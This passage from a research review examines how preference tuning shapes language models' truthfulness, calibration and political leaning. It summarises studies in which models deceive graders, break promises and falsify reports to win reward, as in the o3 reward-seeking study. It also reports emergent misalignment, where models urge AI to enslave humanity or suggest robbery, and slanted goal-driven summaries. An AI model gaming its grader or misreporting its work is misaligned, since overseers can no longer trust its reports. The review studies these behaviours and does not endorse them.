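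Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had made its statements less faithful to those beliefs, rather than making the beliefs less accurate. The experiment used small models and a reward that made deception an easy way to score well, so it shows how badly preference tuning can go wrong when graders rely entirely on the model for information, but not how often that happens in commercial training.

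Training models for political persuasion can also make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Post-training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. These methods worked by getting models to present a lot of relevant information quickly. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

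A model that packs more claims into an argument may run out of accurate ones, so that result doesn't prove that false claims persuade people better than true ones. Developers don't normally train general assistants to change people's politics, but preference judgements can accidentally reward the same qualities if graders prefer the answer that makes the more convincing case.

### Guessing and calibration

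A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For instance, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Confidence can mean either the probability the model assigns to an answer or how sure it says it is, and the two may differ.

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text, which encourages calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well will still produce some false statements, even under ideal conditions. If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, its best prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365. When it has to continue "She was born on", it still produces a date, which is almost certainly wrong.

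Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but common scoring rules discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, and any guess that could be right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess with probability p of being right averages p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so guessing scores higher only when p is above one half.

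Kalai's team wants developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also encourages guessing directly if the checking program gives zero to both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know".

Preference tuning can also make a model overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that fine-tuning often sharpens a model's probabilities. Sharpening can improve accuracy and harm calibration at the same time. Suppose a model gives two possible dates for a treaty probabilities of 70% and 30%, and in cases like this the first date is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. If it picks dates at random with those probabilities, it is right 58% of the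 time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If tuning raises the first date's probability to nearly 100%, the model is right almost 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident.

Now suppose the reward model scores the likelier date one point higher. Tuning with β = 0.5 raises that date's probability to about 95%. The model is now right 68% of the time, because it gives the likelier date more often. But it assigns 95% probability to a date that is right in only 70% of such cases. Tuning therefore helps people who just want the likeliest date, but hurts those who rely on the model's confidence to decide what to check.

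Liang and colleagues found that after RLHF, their models claimed that a feature was present much more often, and the increase was greatest when the models themselves assigned it a low probability. A tuned model's expressed confidence can therefore be a poor guide to the probabilities it still computes.

### Models that aim at what the grader wants

In the cases so far, the model has learned whichever answers scored well. A capable model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single reinforcement learning run, which trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

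Behaviour alone can't reveal the habit when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore used generated documents to change what the model believed about the two, much as Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false baking temperature. They gave one copy of the model documents stating that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leadership wants honesty, and gave another copy documents stating the reverse.

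Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

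The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The researchers also tested four versions of o3 on neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and found that the tendency to side with the grader grew over the training run. Choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

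This evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the documents may have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend. The training also differed from preference tuning, since much of it presumably relied on automatic checks. But human judgements create the same incentive, because predicting what graders like is a good way to score well on almost any prompt.

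If a model learned to please graders who mostly share a political view, its answers could lean their way even on questions they never judged. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference pairs usually teach a model little about which side to take. But a model that tries to please its graders would need only a rough idea of who they are, which it could get from a few revealing pairs or from articles about AI companies in its pretraining text.

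A model that believed its graders valued neutrality would give neutral answers, so the effect wouldn't have to be partisan. Those answers might change if the model's beliefs about its graders changed. Højmark's method could test this with two sets of documents, one describing graders as left-leaning and the other as right-leaning. The experiments so far involved no political questions.

When graders share a view, their ratings can also favor factual errors. If nearly all of them believe the same false statistic because it supports their side, they will mark down an answer that corrects it, and the reward model will learn to score such answers lower.

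### Checkable facts, expert consensus and open disputes

When graders can easily check the facts, preference tuning probably improves truthfulness more often than it harms it. Graders notice the errors, programs can check many of the answers, and a model that has learned a fact is unlikely to agree with someone who denies it. The main dangers are that the model guesses when it hasn't learned the answer and abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

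Answers are harder to grade when experts agree but many other people disagree with them, as on the safety of vaccines. The annotator has to recognize the expert view and prefer it to a fluent argument for the popular mistake. The crowd-workers in Sharma's study became less reliable on the hardest misconceptions, and collecting more judgements from similar people would mostly reproduce their errors. Whether tuning makes answers to these questions more truthful depends on who the graders are and whether they can look things up.

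Graders have no agreed answer to reward on open disputes, so other preferences have more influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preference for agreement with the user in three sets of human judgements. For each kind of user claim, they took the percentage of comparisons in which graders chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the percentage in which graders chose the less agreeable one.

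| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual and contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Annotators preferred agreement with a factual claim less strongly when the claim was contested than when it was correct, as they should if they care about accuracy. But in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, they preferred agreement with contested moral claims at least as strongly as agreement with correct facts. The preference for agreement was weak throughout Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so the choice of annotators may not explain the whole gap.

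An answer to a contested question still makes factual claims and expresses some degree of certainty, so a grader who prefers it for its politics may also reward its errors. Hackenburg's team checked individual factual claims in political answers, but only in models trained or prompted to persuade. The before-and-after comparisons of general preference tuning covered mathematics, medicine and a simulated shop, so the effect of this tuning on factual accuracy in political answers is still largely unmeasured.

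## Can factual accuracy be separated from value judgement?

Separating facts from values is usually possible in a single claim but much harder in a whole answer. Anyone can check a wage figure without deciding what wages should be, but values influence the choice of which figures to include, how to describe them and how much evidence to require. Training mixes facts and values further. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements have developed a political leaning, and models trained on harmless false answers have started to behave badly in general.

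### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move without explanation from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. He thought that "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", and could not see how anyone could deduce it from the earlier claims. Philosophers usually take this to mean that no set of purely factual premises logically entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, "a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty" does not entail "the government ought to raise the minimum wage". The argument also needs a premise such as "the government ought to do whatever reduces poverty", which no further fact about poverty can provide.

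Arthur Prior offered a counterexample to the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" in *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960). "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The usual reply is that this argument gives nobody a reason to do anything, since it would still be valid if any other statement replaced the one about New Zealanders.

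Hume's point is about arguments. It leaves open whether every sentence is either factual or evaluative, and it doesn't imply that values are arbitrary.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), denied that every statement is either purely factual or purely evaluative. His main example is the word "cruel", which can be used to criticize, as when a parent calls a teacher cruel, or to explain, as when a historian writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion. Evidence could show that the historian's explanation is wrong.

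Opponents try to split such words into a factual description and a value judgement, so that "cruel" means "causing great suffering" plus a judgement that this is wrong. Putnam replies that the description doesn't fit the same cases as the word. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics, but they weren't normally cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a talented young person to waste that talent may be cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam argues that a person has to understand the moral point of the word to see what the cases of cruelty have in common.

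A writer can often avoid the problem by being more specific. "The guards gave the prisoners no food for three days" is easier to check than "the guards were cruel", and people who disagree about the guards can all accept it. But the specific version leaves something out, and readers may take a refusal to say "cruel" as a judgement in itself. The same difficulty arises with "terrorist", "exploitation" and "regime".

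Putnam also argues that science depends on values such as coherence and simplicity, which scientists use to choose between theories that fit the data. These are standards of good reasoning, though, and people with opposite politics can share them.

### How much evidence is enough?

Values can also affect which factual claims people accept, as Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a scientist needs much more confidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

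A short calculation makes the point precise. Suppose that stating a false claim does harm a, and that failing to state a true one does harm b. If the claim has probability p, stating it does less expected harm when (1 − p) × a is smaller than p × b, which means when

p > a / (a + b)

The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 99% if stating a falsehood is 99 times as bad as leaving out a truth. Evidence determines p, but a and b are judgements about harm.

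Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis often serves several purposes, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all. For example, the chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains active virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals.

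Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a second claim about that confidence.

Heather Douglas agreed with Rudner in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists make similar decisions long before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, pathologists evaluated the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of cancers. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks public health. Any later estimate of the danger from dioxin depends on these classifications.

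In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not take the place of evidence. For example, a regulator may demand strong proof that a chemical is safe because a mistake could kill people, but the regulator's wish for it to be safe is not evidence that it is.

A language model faces the same decision when choosing between "X causes Y" and "X may cause Y". It could follow Jeffrey's advice and give a probability, though this only helps if the model is calibrated. Otherwise, someone has to decide how confident the model must be before it states the claim outright. In the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues discuss, the penalty for a wrong answer sets this threshold. Raising the penalty from one point to nine raises the confidence needed for a worthwhile guess from 50% to 90%. The facts being tested don't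 determine which penalty is right.

### A policy question taken apart

In July 2019, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces nonpartisan estimates for Congress, examined a proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15 by 2025. The CBO estimated that 17 million workers would get a raise and that the number of people in poverty would fall by 1.3 million. Its median estimate was that 1.3 million workers would lose their jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million.

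An answer to the question might include any of these statements:

| Statement | Kind | What evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 million workers would get a raise. | Factual claim | All of it, in principle |
| The increase would cost jobs. | Factual claim, uncertain | How likely job losses are, but not how likely they must be before a writer says "would" |
| Higher pay for millions matters more than 1.3 million jobs. | Value judgement | The numbers, but not how to weigh them |
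| Employers and workers should be free to agree on any wage. | Value judgement | What happens when they are free to do so, but not whether they should be |
| Everyone who works deserves a living wage. | Mixed | What rent and food cost, but not what counts as a decent life or who deserves one |
| This is a job-killing mandate. | Mixed | How many jobs would go, but not how many justify the phrase |

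On the CBO's median estimate, about 13 workers would get a raise for each one who lost a job. Research can't show whether that is a good trade-off. Someone who thinks losing a job is far worse than earning a few dollars less an hour may oppose the minimum wage increase, while someone who cares most about the total income of low-paid workers may support it. Someone who believes the state should not set wages may oppose it regardless of the estimates.

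The statement about job losses is factual, but the CBO's range of estimated losses starts at about zero. A writer who worries most about workers being caught unprepared may state the losses without a hedge, while one who worries about scaring voters away from a useful policy may write "might cost jobs". By Douglas's standard, both wordings are legitimate as long as neither writer treats hopes for the policy as evidence about its effects.

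An assistant could give the estimates with their ranges, state the main value premises and say which conclusion each supports. This would separate most of the facts from most of the values, though the assistant would still have to choose its words and decide which estimates to include.

### Reward models trained only on truth

Companies and governments often want models to be both truthful and politically neutral. If training could keep facts and values apart, teaching a model to prefer true statements would leave its politics alone. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this on reward models. They started with base versions of Pythia in three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each one to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets:

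- TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions
- FEVER, which contains claims about people and things in Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models, such as "orangutans are great apes"

The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. For example, one said the law should require paid family leave, and the other said employers should decide. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

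The size and direction of the gap varied by topic. The figures below come from the paper's regression, which pools all 12 combinations. Each figure is the overall effect of political leaning plus the effect for that topic.

| Topic | Score of right-leaning statements minus left-leaning ones |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
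| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

These gaps are small. If the scores follow the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.23 gives the left-leaning statement about a 56% chance of being preferred. Strong tuning could still make a small gap matter. With β = 0.1, ideal tuning would multiply the odds of the left-leaning statement by about ten. But Fulay and colleagues didn't use the reward models to tune a language model, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

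In the same study, all three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data also scored left-leaning statements higher, so training for truth is not the only way to produce this leaning.

No direct replication seems to have appeared since. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German test that matches voters with parties. They found a similar trend, with larger models agreeing more with left-leaning parties. But they compared existing models and didn't train any for truthfulness, so their study doesn't test the same claim.

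### Why might training on facts favour the left?

Political content in the facts themselves can't explain much of the result unless Fulay and colleagues missed a lot of it. They searched for it before training, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it.

Writing style is another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements share certain words, a reward model could learn to give both lower scores. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by language models, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, the classifier's leaning had no clear relation to that of the reward models.

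This classifier could miss patterns that depend on meaning. Many false statements in FEVER deny or restrict something, such as the claim that Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports. Many of the right-leaning statements also oppose something, such as abortion or clean energy subsidies. A reward model might learn to give denials lower scores in general, even when the words differ, though this still needs a direct test. Such a pattern could explain why the result was reversed for the death penalty, which the left usually wants to ban. It explains taxation less well, because opposition to taxes usually comes from the right.

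Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned political associations in pretraining. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in Pythia's pretraining data, as in all the training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. If the accurate, well-edited text in Pythia's data also tends to lean left, a reward model that learns to favour such text would favour left-leaning statements too. The imbalance alone doesn't show whether the accurate text leans left.

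The political statements also contain factual claims. One left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and its counterpart is that subsidies distort the market and waste money. A reward model that had learned to score true statements higher should favour whichever claim has better support, and this would be accuracy rather than bias. But accuracy doesn't explain the results by topic well. Scientists agree much more about the causes of climate change than economists do about the effects of labour unions, yet the leftward gap was more than three times as large for unions as for climate change. The evidence on the death penalty also doesn't clearly favour the right. In 2012, the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether it deters murder.

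A better test would include true statements that help the left, true statements that help the right, and false statements of both kinds. A reward model that responded only to truth would score the two groups of true statements equally. Researchers would also need to train reward models on some other quality, such as clarity, to see whether those models develop the same leaning.

### Does honesty require a left-wing leaning?

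Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, uses this result to support a much stronger claim, that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model follows expert consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. A harmless model avoids hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, and these concerns are closer to liberal morality than to the conservative emphasis on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hagendorff therefore thinks the leaning should not be treated as a defect.

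The argument about honesty has some merit. If supporters of one party reject a well-supported finding more often, an accurate model's answers will contradict them more often. But which findings each party rejects depends on the country and the time, so accuracy doesn't make a left-wing leaning inevitable. The argument also applies only to factual claims. A model's answers can attribute global warming to human activity without taking a position on carbon taxes, nuclear power or sea walls.

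The argument about harmlessness is about values, not accuracy. Hagendorff says developers' guidelines cover harm and fairness but leave out authority and loyalty. If so, the models' leaning follows from the developers' choice of values, and they could have chosen others. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-led governments with better outcomes, including less inequality and less militarization. But the left and right disagree partly about whether these outcomes are better.

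### False answers and general misconduct

Training on false answers can change much more than what a model knows. The first evidence came from a related experiment, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none before training. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

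Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers but not after training on correct ones. When a user needed money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also found a feature inside the model linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made misaligned responses more common, and weakening it made them less common. The model seems to learn to write like the kind of person who would give such answers, much as Joshi and colleagues' models learned to write like an accurate or inaccurate group.

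Much of this advice could hurt someone, so harm rather than falsehood might be responsible. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used false answers with no harmful content about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. One answer at the mildest level places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the most extreme has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Models trained on false mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time at the mildest level and over 60% of the time at the most extreme.

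The researchers think the cause is a conflict between the model's answers and what it still represents as true. To test this, they taught a model 12 false facts in two ways. In one version, the training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never indicate that it was false. In the other, they came from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the plain assertions, those that still represented the true fact most strongly tended to behave worst.

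The evidence for this cause is incomplete. The most extreme answers are also the most absurd, so they may teach a model to act like a prankster or a liar, whatever it believes. Wang and colleagues found the opposite order, with slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice, but their test excluded absurd answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only SFT with a small set of added parameters, on Qwen and Gemma models.

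The effect also varies by topic. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a version of OLMo 3 7B trained on wrong career advice misbehaved most on questions about safety and harm, and less on questions about its worldview or everyday relationships.

Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove all measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

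These studies measured harmful conduct rather than political leaning. But they make it less surprising that training on facts could affect a model's values, because a model can learn from an answer what kind of speaker would give it.

### Accurate training text can shift stances too

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, measured political leaning directly. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers, after checking that all the answers were factually defensible. The model then shifted in the same direction on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.17 to the left or 0.19 to the right. Training on answers about hiring and workplace disputes that emphasized structural causes moved the model left by 0.15.

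A language model scored these answers, and other tests found smaller effects. On opinion survey questions, the tested model's partisan score was 0.05 before training, 0.01 after the right-leaning economics answers and 0.07 after the left-leaning ones. The shifts were smaller in Google's Gemma 3. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the shift to the left and removed most of the shift to the right.

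In another experiment, researchers wrote accurate answers about food safety in a neutral style, then rewrote them in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of "pure" and "compromised" food, without changing the facts. A third set of answers was false. They scored the trained models' answers to health questions from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). The original model scored 0.10. Training on the neutral answers lowered the score slightly, while the wellness-style answers raised it to 0.58 and the false answers raised it to 0.98. The model trained on the wellness style also challenged users' delusions less firmly.

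Some of this change may only be in how the model writes, because the wellness style also raised scores by 0.27 on control questions. Still, a dataset's tone can make a model more credulous even if every answer is accurate. The experiment therefore supports the idea that Fulay's reward models could have learned a leaning from something other than the facts in their training data.

### True sentences, slanted answers

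A similar problem can occur within a single answer. One summary of the CBO report could say that 17 million workers would get a raise and 1.3 million fewer people would be poor. Another could say that 1.3 million workers would probably lose their jobs and that the loss could reach 3.7 million. Checking each sentence separately would turn up no errors in either summary, but people who read only one would get a very different impression of the policy from people who read only the other.

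In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured how an organization's goals slant summaries of fixed facts. They wrote 160 scenarios about choices such as picking a health plan, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts. Each model summarized the same facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once as a representative of an organization that wanted a certain outcome, such as more families joining the plan. The instructions never told the model to mislead anyone.

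The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. On average, the 12 model set-ups included unfavourable facts 99.6% of the time with neutral instructions and 98.5% with a goal. The goal had more effect on order and wording. A favourable fact came before an unfavourable one about 11 percentage points more often, and all 12 set-ups used more favourable wording. Seven also gave significantly more space to the favourable facts.

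In one example, the neutral summary gives a health plan's annual limit on out-of-pocket costs as $8,900, and the other gives it as "just $8,900". The second summary also describes the plan's refusal to cover most treatment outside its network as an "emergency safety net" and adds an unsupported claim that the refusal keeps premiums low. That claim means the summary isn't entirely true, but the word "just" slants the figure without changing it.

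Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. For the 25 pairs with the highest slant scores, in 56% of their judgements they picked the goal-driven summary as giving a more favourable impression than the facts justified. For the 25 pairs with the lowest scores, they did so in 14% of judgements. A small language model did the main scoring, and it matched a human check on 79% of a sample of wording judgements.

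JANUS probably understates the importance of selection. A summary has room for all six facts, but an answer about the minimum wage has to leave out nearly everything economists have written on the subject. The models in JANUS also had an explicit goal, so the results don't show how much models slant answers without one.

Political questions rarely come with a neutral summary to compare an answer against. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's answers to the same request about subjects associated with opposite sides. Asked to criticize Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm. When the request was about Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticized particular laws, governments and movements. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, but comparing them shows that the model treated the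 two religions differently.

### Which separations work in practice?

Checking individual claims works well when evidence can settle them. People with opposite politics can agree on what the Congressional Budget Office estimated, and a model can learn to report that estimate correctly. Stating value premises openly also works for many policy questions. Reporting probabilities removes the hidden judgement about how much evidence is enough from an answer, although similar judgements may remain in the research behind it.

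Whole questions are harder to sort into factual and evaluative ones, and some researchers sort them by agreement instead. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first classify each issue as "consensus" or "pluralism". Consensus can rest on scientific certainty, law or widely shared ethics. An answer should hold to the accepted view on consensus issues and include the main perspectives on pluralism issues. The researchers check for false facts in both cases.

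This is practical, because an assistant doesn't need to treat the wrongness of torturing children as an open question just because it is a value judgement. Models may group the two kinds of consensus together anyway, since Ying and colleagues' truth probes worked on both widely accepted moral judgements and empirical facts. But a consensus depends on whom researchers ask. When Chen and colleagues had Gemini judge 500 answers from the viewpoints of people in ten countries, every pair of viewpoints agreed on fewer than 90% of the answers, and the German and Russian viewpoints agreed on fewer than 70%. These figures reflect one model's impressions of national opinion. A local consensus can also be false, especially where the government controls the news.

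The wording of an answer and its choice of facts are the hardest to separate from values, because which facts are relevant depends on what matters to the reader. Developers can at least train a model to treat both sides more alike. Phan and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using GRPO with another language model as the grader. The trained model's score for even-handed wording rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for giving substantial answers to requests from both sides rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Neither score measures accuracy, though. If one side's factual claims have better support, an accurate answer shouldn't treat both sides' claims as equally likely to be true.

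Training is the least reliable place to separate facts from values. Even when every statement in a dataset is accurate, the model also learns from the statements' tone, the choice of topics and the kind of person who seems to have written them. Developers therefore need to measure the model's stances before and after training on such data, even when it contains no politics.

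## How do current models answer contested questions, and what do the tests measure?

When chatbots take a side on American policy questions, they usually take the left-leaning one, but how often they take a side depends on the test. In June 2026, 80% of the 30-word answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave to American political questions contained only left-leaning arguments. That summer, another OpenAI model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of 107 Swedish issues. Researchers use four main kinds of test, and each measures something different.

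| Test | What the model does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of the listed options, such as "agree" or "disagree" | Which side it picks when it has to pick one | Users rarely ask questions this way |
| Open question | Answers in its own words | Whether it takes a side when it is free not to | Someone has to judge the slant |
| Writing task | Writes an essay, speech or post about an issue | Which arguments people get when they ask for help with a text | The task's wording may suggest a side |
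| Audit of real accounts | Answers people in their own accounts | What those users see, including the effect of stored information about them | Small samples that are hard to repeat |

### How the format changes the answer

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the results of forced-choice tests depend on the format. It used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but can't stay neutral. The quiz places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave this quiz to language models had told the models to pick an option.

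When the researchers left out that instruction, each of their ten models picked an option for at most about three-quarters of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 answers without a clear choice, 63% argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side and 6% were refusals. Some models picked an option when the prompt added "or I will lose my job", but the two versions of GPT-4 almost never did.

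GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B complied most often, so the researchers tested them with ten wordings of the introductory question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Each model's overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz in 2020, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording.

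The answers changed again when the models had to take a clear stance in a longer text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 usually agreed with 19 statements in the quiz format but disagreed with them in the longer texts, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. A tendency to agree with whatever the quiz presents could explain part of this one-way change, much as a tendency to answer "no" can distort the results of base models.

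Newer chatbots have the same problem. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a test of seven chatbots on the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. Gemini refused to answer at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and sometimes said its choice was arbitrary. Most of the others answered after one or two reminders. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier study, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, which the right-wing site Gab designed to be conservative, gave conservative answers to almost everything. But when asked each question three times, it gave inconsistent answers on 42.5% of them.

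*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a practical way to compare many models, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different quizzes. Grok's two results are an exception. Forcing a model to choose can reveal a leaning even if the model normally gives balanced answers, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary user would read.

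### Open questions about American politics

In 2025, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 topics, including school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and collected 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

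Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw a leftward slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. On average, they saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and of higher quality.

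Agreement between Democrats and Republicans is good evidence that the slant isn't only the opposing side's perception. The questions were also mostly about values, so readers were probably not mistaking facts for bias. One answer from an Alibaba model included the claim that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" but no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Hall accepts, however, that readers may find an inaccurate answer neutral or an accurate one slanted.

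The Washington Post reused these questions in June 2026 but limited answers to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for each model.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
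|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok did so more often than any other model, including on transgender rights, but it gave only left-leaning arguments even more often. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, where each answer counts for about 3 percentage points, so the difference between Claude and Grok may be a single answer.

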